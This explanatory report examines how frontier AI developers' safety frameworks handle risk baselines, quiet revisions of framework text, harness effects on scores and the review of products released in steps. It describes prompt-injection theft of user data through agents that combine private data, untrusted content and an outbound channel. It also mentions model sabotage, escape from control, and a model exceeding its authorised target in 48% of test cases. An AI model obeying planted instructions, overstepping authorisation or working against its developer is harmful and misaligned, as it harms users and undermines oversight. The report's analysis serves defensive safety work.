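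The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* calls the same problem "risk creep". The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so these companies know about the danger. The paper treats the choice of baseline as an open question and describes several approaches. Under its earlier policy, for example, Anthropic first assessed a model against a fixed 2023 baseline but could consider rivals when it later decided which safeguards to require.

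Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), looked at the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025. At least six referred to rivals' models, explicitly or by implication:

| Company | How rivals could affect its decisions in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | could lower required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
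| OpenAI | could adjust safeguards under the three conditions |
| Google DeepMind | could adjust security if similar public models had weaker security |
| Meta | counted a model as critical only if the harm would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | considered what a model added to available tools, including downloadable models |
| Amazon | considered what a model added to public research and existing tools |

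Suppose two companies release models that can each help someone build the same weapon. If a reviewer applies Meta's test literally, neither model is critical, because the attack could happen using the other one. GovAI found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

### The case for comparing with rivals

The main argument for judging releases by marginal risk is that refusing to provide what is already available prevents little harm. If anybody can download a model that will explain a dangerous procedure, an attacker whom ChatGPT refuses can use that model instead. The refusal may still block a scientist with a good reason to ask.

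Strict safeguards take time and money, and a careful company that adopts them alone may lose ground to a careless one. The Frontier Model Forum adds that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, which a baseline fixed in 2023 would not reflect. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little data on how likely one is, but testers can compare what people can do with and without a model.

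GovAI accepts that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but objects to using rivals as the baseline. For misuse, the defence holds only under certain conditions:

- Attackers know about the rival's dangerous model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing by using both models together.

The brief calls the first two questionable and the last unlikely. Two companies' models may have different strengths, so an attacker could use one to plan and the other to write code. Neither company's release review would normally test for this combined capability.

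The defence that rivals' products are just as dangerous is weaker when the harm is accidental. If a chatbot gives bad advice to people in distress, the number of people harmed depends on how many use it. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would have been just as harmful to ChatGPT's users if every other chatbot had been sycophantic too.

Comparing a new model with those already released works worst for loss of control. If each model has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster by escaping its developer's control, the chance of a disaster is about 2% with two such models and 9.6% with ten. GovAI warns that the true figure could be higher, because escaped models might help each other.

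The argument is therefore most convincing when applied to a determined attacker who can choose freely among models, especially when one of them is downloadable and nobody can withdraw it. It is much weaker when a rival developer runs its model on its own servers and could soon fix the problem.

#### What does a company know about its rivals?

Even where the argument works in principle, a developer needs to know that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own and has weaker safeguards. Companies struggle to establish how dangerous their own models are. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them.

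A rival's model is harder to judge. Its developer may exaggerate its abilities or keep some of its safeguards secret. Competitive pressure also gives a company a reason to believe that its rival is careless.

When a developer is unsure whether its own model is High, the safe assumption is therefore that it is, which is how OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent. It is safer to assume that a rival's model isn't High if the developer is unsure, because a High rating could become a reason to lower safeguards.

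### If every developer reasons this way

Suppose five developers offer equally dangerous models, and an attacker could use any of them for the same attack. If one developer withdrew its model, the attacker would use another, so each developer can truthfully say that its own model makes no difference. Yet withdrawing all five would prevent the attack.

GovAI compares this to the case of a worker who became ill after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at that mine. Courts in some places reject that argument and hold every owner liable.

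The argument can't justify the first dangerous release, because at that point nothing comparable is available. That release has to come from a developer with lower standards or from a mistake. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed a third possibility, because it applied even if a rival was only "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. Two companies with similar policies could each have lowered their safeguards because they expected the other to pass it. OpenAI's clause avoids this by requiring confirmation that the rival has already acted.

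Companies can also get there gradually. Suppose developers A, B and C take turns, and each accepts a release that is up to 2 units riskier than the riskiest product on the market:

| Release | Developer | Total risk | Increase over the market | Increase over its own last product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | C | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | A | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | B | 10 | 2 | 6 |
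| 6 | C | 12 | 2 | 6 |

No release exceeds the tolerance, but the sixth takes the market's riskiest product past a limit of 10. Each company's own product now rises by 6 units with each release. If the companies had applied the same tolerance to increases over their own previous releases, they would have refused the second product, so in this case a rival's product is an even weaker baseline than the company's own model from last month.

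A company that keeps to a fixed limit of 10 can't stop other companies from exceeding it. This is the strongest argument for comparing releases with rivals' products, and it also supports a limit that all developers share. GovAI doesn't propose a shared limit in the brief, which had no formal peer review. It concludes that the industry shouldn't accept comparison with rivals as good practice without much more analysis and public discussion.

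### Anthropic's new starting point

Anthropic drew a different conclusion from the same problem and rewrote its policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company did so mainly because the risk depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argued that if it stopped to build safeguards while others went ahead, less responsible companies could take the lead.

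Anthropic's old policy set a high level of future safeguards, which the company could lower if rivals did not have similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts from a lower level and adds stronger safeguards if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic still commits to some protections whatever its rivals do, including those already in place against chemical and biological weapons.

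This matters for a sequence of releases because the stronger standard may now never come into force, and Anthropic doesn't have to make any decision that outsiders could notice. Under the old policy, Anthropic could lower a standard only by choosing to, and it had promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk when it did.

The new policy requires Anthropic's Risk Reports to discuss both total and marginal risk. If a decision to go ahead relies partly on marginal risk, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same, so comparison with rivals can raise standards as well as lower them.

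Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would have paused under the old policy, and thought the old policy's escape clause gave the company a reason to claim that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Honesty about the risk is an improvement, but Anthropic's policy now allows it to report publicly that the total risk is unacceptable and release anyway.

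### When the limit moves

A developer can keep its baseline fixed and still let more through by changing the limit. OpenAI is rewriting its framework as its models approach or cross the thresholds in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. There is a good reason to revise limits at that point, because a developer learns most about a danger when its models get close to it, but that is also when keeping the old limit would hold the developer back most.

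*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines how developers' frameworks change and how much developers tell readers about the changes. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, which contained 710 commitments. The pairs all come from the seven developers that had published more than one version.

For each commitment, Zhu recorded whether the next version kept it, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu called a change *material* if it affected, for instance, what the commitment covered, how binding it was or what would trigger it. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn about the change.

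| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Material changes that the account did not clearly identify (strict standard) | 252 of 392 (64%) |
| Material changes that the account did not identify even in general terms (lenient standard) | 118 of 392 (30%) |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 230 of 306 (75%) |

The gap between 64% and 30% consists of changes for which the accounts mentioned a type of commitment but not what had happened to it. Both figures cover eight of the pairs, because xAI published no account for the other four.

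The 75% figure makes the changes look worse than they are because it leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. If those count as changes too, the weakened, removed and relocated commitments make up just under half of the total. A simple count also gives equal weight to a minor reporting promise and a promise to halt development, so it can't show whether a framework as a whole has become weaker.

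More troubling, the changes that weakened commitments were harder to spot. Readers could not clearly identify 70% of them, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened commitments. Someone who relied on the developers' accounts would therefore get too favourable an impression.

#### A threshold without its number

In one of Zhu's examples, the baseline itself changed. One version of Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version referred only to "historical rates", although DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

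The revision removed both the "2x" figure and the 2020–2024 baseline. The figure was only an example, but outsiders could hold the company to it. Suppose AI research moves 1.8 times as fast in 2027 as it did in 2020–2024, then speeds up by the same factor again by 2029. It would then be moving 3.24 times as fast as in 2020–2024, but a reviewer who used 2027 as the baseline would see only a 1.8-fold increase, which is less than a doubling.

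Zhu found that revisions repeatedly removed numbers like this from thresholds and triggers, and the same kind of revision removed Anthropic's old compute trigger. In Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, 58 of 86 material changes were not clear from the company's account. For example, Anthropic never mentioned that it had removed a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI replaced a commitment to continue outside researchers' access with wording that left this to its discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change.

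Listing more of the individual changes seemed to help, although eight pairs are too few to be sure. Longer explanations did not help much. The clearest way to list changes is a *redline*, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Zhu checked one of Anthropic's redlines and found that it showed all five material changes, while the company's changelog and version history left two of them unclear. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

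Zhu would require developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. OpenAI has promised a changelog with reasons for material updates to its Frontier Governance Framework, but reasons alone wouldn't meet this standard, because a company can explain why it wanted a more flexible policy without listing the promises it dropped.

#### How far to trust the figures

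Language models did much of the coding. Zhu wrote the coding rules, settled the disputed cases, and was the only person who checked the coding. No other person coded the documents independently. The models were all versions of Claude, which Anthropic makes, so they were used to help assess their own developer's policy.

The models' answers mostly matched Zhu's on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction. They matched less well on whether a developer had announced a change clearly or vaguely, and for two further models agreement on this was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The 64% figure depends on this distinction, so it is less reliable than the finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them.

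The result also depends on how finely the commitments are divided. When Zhu counted changed sections of a document instead of individual commitments, the strict figure fell to 49% and the lenient one to 20%. There is also no comparison with other industries, so 64% might be normal for documents of this kind.

None of this shows that developers meant to hide anything. Changelog writers may describe the main themes of a revision and overlook the details, or they may prefer to talk about what they have added. Some of the weakened commitments may also have been bad rules that should have been removed.

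A reviewer who checks a release against the current framework accepts every earlier revision as part of the baseline, whatever the motive for it and whether or not it was announced. To find out whether the limit has moved, the reviewer needs to compare the current text with the version in force at the product's last full assessment, and check whether the release would have passed under that version too.

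## Do reviews test the product as a whole?

Once reviewers have a fixed limit, they can test against it either the model on its own or the product with all the tools, data, permissions and safeguards its users will have. Testing only the model may miss a joint capability.

Developers are inconsistent about testing the product as a whole. OpenAI's framework requires it to test with strong tools for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. Testing is patchier for harms that depend on a user's own data and permissions. If a customer connects the last component, the developer may never have tested the complete product.

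### How much the set-up matters

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. It published both scores on the same day in September 2026.

The same model, Astra, ran in two harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness also kept Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations.

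| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is almost as large. Even at maximum effort, Astra scored 34 points lower in the standard harness than it did in the other harness with reasoning effort off.

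ARC Prize sensibly uses the standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms, but a safety reviewer needs to know how much the model can do for someone who sets it up well. If a developer had decided that a score of 80% on some hacking test would call for stronger safeguards, then with a gap like this one, whether the model got them would depend on the choice of harness.

OpenAI had found the same problem two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games with both settings on. In the official harness, the model lost its reasoning after every move and, once the record grew long, its oldest moves too. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra point to the same problem. ChatGPT already used both settings, so the official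 test measured a weaker system than the one OpenAI's customers had.

Other tests show gaps of very different sizes. In SWE-bench Verified and the related SWE-bench Pro, models try to fix problems in real software:

| Model | Test | Weaker harness | Stronger harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | about 33% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% | 55.4% |
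| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 76.8% | 77.6% |

The first row comes from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), which compared a simple harness with the best public one. The second comes from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), and the third from the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). The small gap in the third row suggests that the choice of harness matters less when both are good. But the survey also found that more complex harnesses aren't reliably better, so reviewers can't just pick the most complex one.

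Stronger models don't necessarily depend less on the harness. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on general-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model tested, gained the most from the more structured harnesses on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Its accuracy varied by 28 points across harnesses, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software fault count as failures. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points.

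One of Starace's harnesses also had different tools from the other two, so he can't fully separate the effect of the tools from the effect of how the harness organised the work. This limitation matters less for a release review, because a release can change either.

### Testing for the most a model can do

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a rule for elicitation that deals with much of this. Testers should try to get as much out of the model as the attackers they are worried about could. They should use:

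- the most capable settings
- a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions
- the best harness available at the time
- further training as well, if OpenAI plans to publish the weights

OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, so a high score can show that a model has reached a threshold, but the model may have reached it even if the score is low.

Suppose the warning score is 70% and a model gets 60%. A better harness that added 28 points, as in Starace's largest gap, would raise the model's score to 88%. To allow for a gain of that size, reviewers would have to treat any score of 42% or more as a warning. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account, but it doesn't specify a margin in the framework.

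It's also unclear when testers have done enough. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out that there is always some way to improve a model's performance. They cite a case in which researchers used tools, written reasoning and other techniques to raise scores on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times. Testers could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but Shah and colleagues consider this too cautious to be a good use of testers' time, and leave the right amount of effort as an open question.

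*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) aimed to find the worst case but says it may still have underestimated what its model could do, partly because the agents had only basic browser and terminal tools.

When a developer releases a product in steps, strong elicitation can also cover later releases in advance. Suppose testers in January give a model a browser, a terminal and a memory that the product doesn't have yet, and the model stays well below the limit. The developer can then add those tools over the year without giving the model an ability that nobody has measured, provided the model and the strength of the tools stay the same.

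This doesn't work for a tool that nobody thought of in January. It also doesn't cover harms that depend on what the product can access, because a model in a test environment isn't logged into a real person's email.

#### Safety scores can change too

These tests measure ability with refusals switched off. Reviewers also need to know how the finished product behaves with its safeguards on, and a new harness can change that behavior too.

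Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and unnecessary refusals, both directly and in three harnesses. Two of the harnesses lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points each. The third splits a question into parts, has separate copies of the model work on them and then combines the answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points.

Part of that drop may come from changes in question format rather than from the models becoming less safe. The third harness often left out the multiple-choice options when it divided up a question, and Gringras found that changing a question's format could move scores by 5 to 20 points.

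The averages also hide big differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, the third harness made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Gringras concludes that developers have to test each configuration. His results don't support the stronger claim that adding a harness generally makes a model less safe, and they are weak evidence about agents that can act on a user's accounts, because his tests only involved answering questions.

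### Working backwards from a harm

Reviewers can't test every combination of features, but they can narrow the search with a *threat model*, a description of how a particular harm could happen. They start with the harm and ask who might cause it, what that person would need, and which parts of the product could supply it. For biological weapons, OpenAI divides the process into five stages, from forming the idea to releasing the weapon, and tests whether a model could help at each. Its tests cover the information a model gives and its ability to use tools for tasks such as ordering materials online.

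This can greatly reduce the number of groups to test. The earlier product has 20 features, which form 1,140 groups of three. Suppose a certain harm needs three ingredients, and four features supply the first, five supply the second and three supply the third. If no feature supplies more than one, only 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 groups contain all three ingredients. Reviewers may not need to test all 60, because removing the three features that supply the third ingredient would leave every group without it.

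When the developer proposes a 21st feature, reviewers can ask which of the capability's ingredients it supplies. If it supplies the last missing one, the product would then have them all.

A threat model also gives reviewers a list of assumptions to recheck. OpenAI's framework requires staff to identify safeguards against each way a severe harm could happen in a planned deployment, and a way to measure how well those safeguards work. Staff may argue, for example, that a misaligned model can't cause the harm because it lacks the necessary permissions or any channel to act through. That argument can become false when the developer adds email in a later release. Reviewers should notice the change if they check every release against the arguments they have already relied on.

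But reviewers can only work backwards from harms they have thought of. Reviewers using a threat model focused on hackers could easily have missed the bank account example from Zhang and colleagues, in which both updates were routine.

The framework also leaves out most ordinary harms because it covers only *severe* harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The theft of one user's emails through an assistant falls far below that threshold. OpenAI handles smaller harms through other safety work, but its public rules about what triggers a review were not written for them. This is unfortunate because the best-understood dangerous combination of features can cause these smaller harms.

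### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three things that together let an attacker steal a user's data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to send data out

An AI agent can be used to steal private data if it has access to that data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. The attacker plants an instruction in the text to collect the data and send it away, and the agent may obey. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for this kind of attack. If any one of the three features is missing, the theft fails.

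A single feature can supply more than one of these ingredients. An email tool, for example, can read private messages, receive messages from strangers and send replies. Reviewers will miss this unless they count the ingredients rather than the features.

Ways to send data out are especially easy to overlook, because any tool that can make a web request may be able to do it. If the invented assistant could request any web address, it already had all three ingredients when it got its memory in June, three months before it got email, and the delete button did nothing to change that.

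Something similar happened with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, which could remember users and fetch web pages. Anthropic had restricted which addresses it could visit to prevent this. Willison reported in July 2026 that a researcher had found a gap in the restriction and obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap and said it had already identified the problem internally.

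Willison's 2025 post lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft since April 2023, including products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. Because these were mostly demonstrations by researchers, we can't tell from them how often criminals succeed, but they show that companies repeatedly released the full combination without adequate protection.

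### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a rule for designing agents. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions or some other reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third ingredient because it includes actions such as making a payment or deleting a file, which can do harm even if no data leaves the system.

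Applied to the invented assistant, the rule gives this result:

| Release | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: answers questions | no | no | no |
| March: reads web pages | yes | no | yes, if it can request any address |
| June: remembers the user | yes | yes | yes, if it can request any address |
| September: sends email and pays bills | yes | yes | yes |

Under the rule, the developer would have had to restrict web requests or add supervision in June, and to add supervision in September regardless of what it had done before. The rule sets a fixed limit on the whole product, and reviewers can apply it without running any tests.

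The rule still allows useful products. In Meta's example, an email assistant could comply by reading only messages from trusted senders, by working without access to sensitive data, or by sending messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change configuration during a session, for example by doing research on the open web and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

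#### Where the rule falls short

Meta says the rule addresses only the worst results of prompt injection. It doesn't prevent spam, mistakes by the agent or help for attackers, and Meta presents it as a supplement to ordinary security.

Memory is a problem for a rule that applies to one session at a time, because the invented assistant could save a planted instruction in its notes and act on it in a later session with no web access. Reviewers can fix this by treating notes as untrustworthy if they may contain text from an untrustworthy source, but then an assistant with a memory will nearly always have property A.

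Human supervision may also be much weaker than it sounds. In an Anthropic study described by Willison, 1,053 paid testers approved or refused actions by a coding agent. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automatic checker would have blocked 89% of those commands. A product can therefore comply with the Rule of Two through human supervision even if its users rarely refuse dangerous actions.

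Automatic checks look more promising, and Meta is researching them too. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, all 720 prompt injection attempts failed against three recent Claude models that used the checker. This is a strong result, but it doesn't rule out a low success rate. Even if all the attempts were independent, a true rate of about 0.4% would be roughly consistent with it, and an attacker who made 500 independent attempts at that rate would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The 720 attempts used only 72 scenarios, so the real uncertainty is larger.

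Willison wants more independent evidence and still prefers to remove one of the three ingredients completely. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached users in June 2026, does roughly this by limiting the requests ChatGPT can send out. Planted instructions can still affect ChatGPT's answers, but there are fewer ways for them to send data out. The mode is off by default, and OpenAI's head of security said it isn't meant for everyone because it makes the product less useful.

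### When a customer adds the last piece

A developer can apply the Rule of Two to everything it ships and still have an unsafe product, because many assistants let customers connect outside tools. Willison warns that Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them, encourages people to mix tools from different sources, and that vendors can't protect them once they do. He later made the same point about Notion, a note-taking service whose agent could connect to Gmail, GitHub and other services. Notion left users to decide which connections to switch on, and he thought most were unlikely to understand the danger.

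Suppose a developer's reviewers approve an assistant that has properties A and B but no way to send data out. A customer then adds a connector that posts messages to a chat service, which gives the assistant the third property. The connector's maker sees only a messaging tool, and the developer may not know about the connector. If an assistant accepts any connector, reviewers should assume that somebody will supply the missing property and review the assistant as if it already had it.

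That would make most assistants with open connectors fail the Rule of Two, unless the product itself enforces the rule during use. Meta suggests that each tool should declare which of the three properties it has. The product could then add up the declarations and allow an action, block it or ask for approval. This moves the check from the release review to the moment the combination forms, which is the right time to check components the developer has never seen. The check depends on accurate declarations, though, and a tool's maker could change the tool after the customer has connected it.

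Developers also pass some of the work to their customers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies' security teams to verify who an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. It warns that a valid login doesn't establish which actions are authorised. This is good advice for a large company with a security team, but it won't help someone who connects an agent to their personal inbox.

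For severe risks, the outsider who supplies the missing component is more likely to be an attacker than a careless customer. Raman and colleagues warn about general models being used alongside smaller, specialised AI tools, a combination that a developer would miss if it tested only its own model. Some developers try to allow for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework in which the developer promises to test models in a way that accounts for the tools attackers could currently find elsewhere. But the evaluation gave the framework only 25% for how it handles later enhancements, partly because the framework had too little detail about how the developer does this.

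### What system cards leave out

Recent system cards report tests of some combinations, but mostly for one kind of risk at a time. OpenAI tested dots as a whole product against planted instructions but not for biological risks. It tested ChatGPT agent as a whole product for biological risks, but less fully for cybersecurity risks.

Results about a model's behaviour can also be hard to apply to the product because the tested version may lack the product's safeguards. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in a test informed by the Hugging Face incident, and Astra in none. The GPT-5.6 Sol figure comes from a version without the safeguards that customers' versions have. It is useful evidence about the model, but customers can't use it to work out how often the product would have done the same thing.

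In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its results in each risk area and its reasons for major releases. It doesn't promise to list the tools, stored data, permissions and safeguards in each test. Without that list, outsiders can't tell whether the next feature takes the product beyond what OpenAI has already tested. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* makes the same complaint about published benchmark scores, which are reported with the model's name but without most of the other details.

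As a remedy for its own test, ARC Prize now publishes clearly labeled results from both harnesses. A system card could do the same for dangerous abilities, with one score for the product as customers will receive it and another for the strongest set-up the testers could build. If the scores were far apart, reviewers would know that a later tool or setting might close the gap without any change to the model.

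## Who looks at the whole sequence, and would they notice one planned to pass review?

Someone has to keep track of what changes between one full test of a product and the next. At OpenAI and Anthropic, several groups could do this:

| Group | What it sees | How often | Must it consider earlier releases together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | reports on a model's abilities and safeguards | when a release comes up for review | not explicitly |
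| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | briefings, and information it asks for | around major model releases | not explicitly |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports | every three to six months | yes, for models |
| Outside reviewers of the Risk Reports | one or more sections, with few redactions | mostly when Anthropic chooses | only as far as the report does |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | internal systems | since October 2026 | no published duty |
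| OpenAI's four outside assessors | what an agreed project needs | projects of weeks or months | no published duty |

Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a regular review of accumulated change, but they mostly cover models that people already use. None of these groups has a clear public duty to add up the tools and permissions a product has gained. A sequence planned to pass review would be even harder to recognise, because the best evidence of a plan is in roadmaps and staff messages, which few outsiders can read.

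### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI announced the Safety Advisory Group in late 2023. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), a team of specialists would report on each model's risks to the group and the company's leaders, and the board could veto the leaders' decisions. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or below.

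The April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets out a similar process. Staff describe a model's abilities and safeguards, the group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI said in 2024 that its leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major model releases.

The advisory group is well placed to notice a pattern, since the same people may see one proposal after another. But the framework doesn't explicitly require them to add up all the changes since the last full assessment. They may also never see the smallest changes, because staff can decide that an update doesn't need a new assessment.

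The committee sees even less of the detail, although at least one member is willing to criticise the company. Paul Christiano, a technology adviser to the US government who worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined in September 2026. *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj) reported that, a day after joining the nonprofit board, Christiano said AI developers, including OpenAI, were not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptable. He may well ask what a year of releases adds up to, but he would still depend on staff to tell him about the small ones.

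### A review at each stage

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before it moves to outside users. In its post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it also evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are enough for the model's "capabilities and access". This is a good question because it covers what the model can reach as well as what it can do.

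The same model could do far more damage once OpenAI's employees start using it, because it gains access to more systems. During research, OpenAI keeps its frontier models off the live internet. IT Home, a Chinese technology news site that summarised the post, reported that a model in employee use can reach much more of the internet, as well as Slack (the company's messaging system), code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI responds with live monitoring, and says it now monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

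These reviews happen when a model moves to a new stage, so they don't cover changes made after public release. Suppose OpenAI releases a model to the public in January and gives it ten new tools over the following year. The model is already at the last stage, so none of the tools moves it to a new one. Any review of the combined product then depends on the framework's other triggers, which rely heavily on someone judging that a change is significant.

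OpenAI also wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations and that the board committee may oversee them. The group may see all the important ones in practice, but the wording doesn't guarantee it.

### What goes into a Risk Report

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. For each model it covers, the report describes the ways the model could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about its abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards in place.

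The current policy also requires Anthropic to look back. The company has to discuss changes in its safeguards and decisions it made between reports to use certain high-risk models internally. It must explain how it made those decisions and whether they still seem reasonable given what it has learned since. This is useful because a reviewer who approved something in March may know by July that one of the reasons was wrong.

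The argument that a new model is safe can rest partly on earlier models. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes this approach to sabotage, meaning harm by a model that secretly works against its developer. One part of its argument is based on experience with earlier models and on how Anthropic trains its models, and another on tests of the model's alignment. Earlier models are reasonable evidence, but in a long series each model could be trusted partly because the one before it was. The direct tests therefore have to be strong enough to reveal a slow decline in alignment.

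The August report suggests that looking back can work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Anthropic also gave a less favourable safety verdict than in February. A review of new models alone could easily have missed the gap, because it concerned who could use a model without the filters.

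But if reports come at most six months apart and somebody checks that each safeguard is switched on, an eleven-month gap should show up in an earlier report. Anthropic published its first Risk Report only in February, so we can't tell from the August report how well the schedule will work once it has been running for a few years.

The reports have two other weaknesses as a check on sequences. Anthropic asks whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and it may keep answering yes as both grow, so the question doesn't set a fixed limit on risk. The required contents are also organised around models. Anthropic has to include any other factor that matters to the risk, but the policy doesn't specifically require a list of the tools, connectors and permissions added since the previous report. A joint capability could therefore go unmentioned because nobody realised it mattered.

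### Who checks the Risk Reports?

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information a reasonable safety researcher would need. The trust can also request a review. According to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it hadn't done so for the August report. He said he would request one next time.

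Anthropic has gone beyond this minimum. METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 after reading an unredacted version, then reviewed a revised version in March. On 8 May, METR (2026) published another review, of the February Risk Report's section on automated research. Again there were two versions, and the second covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make.

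Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. In the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. This criticism does not imply that METR thought the risk was high, but a company might not make such a criticism of itself.

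The timing limits what an outside review can stop. Under the policy's formal process, reviewers receive a report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. By then, Anthropic's leaders have approved the report, and the public is already using most of the models it covers. The company says it would like to finish outside reviews before the board's review and may require this later.

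Anthropic can also give different sections to different reviewers, as long as somebody reads each one, so specialists can review what they know best. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that tested ChatGPT agent, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report. But suppose a model gets better at both biology and running experiments without help. Each reviewer might see a modest change, and the policy doesn't require either of them to consider the two together.

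### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access an employee would have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. The two companies have since acted rather differently.

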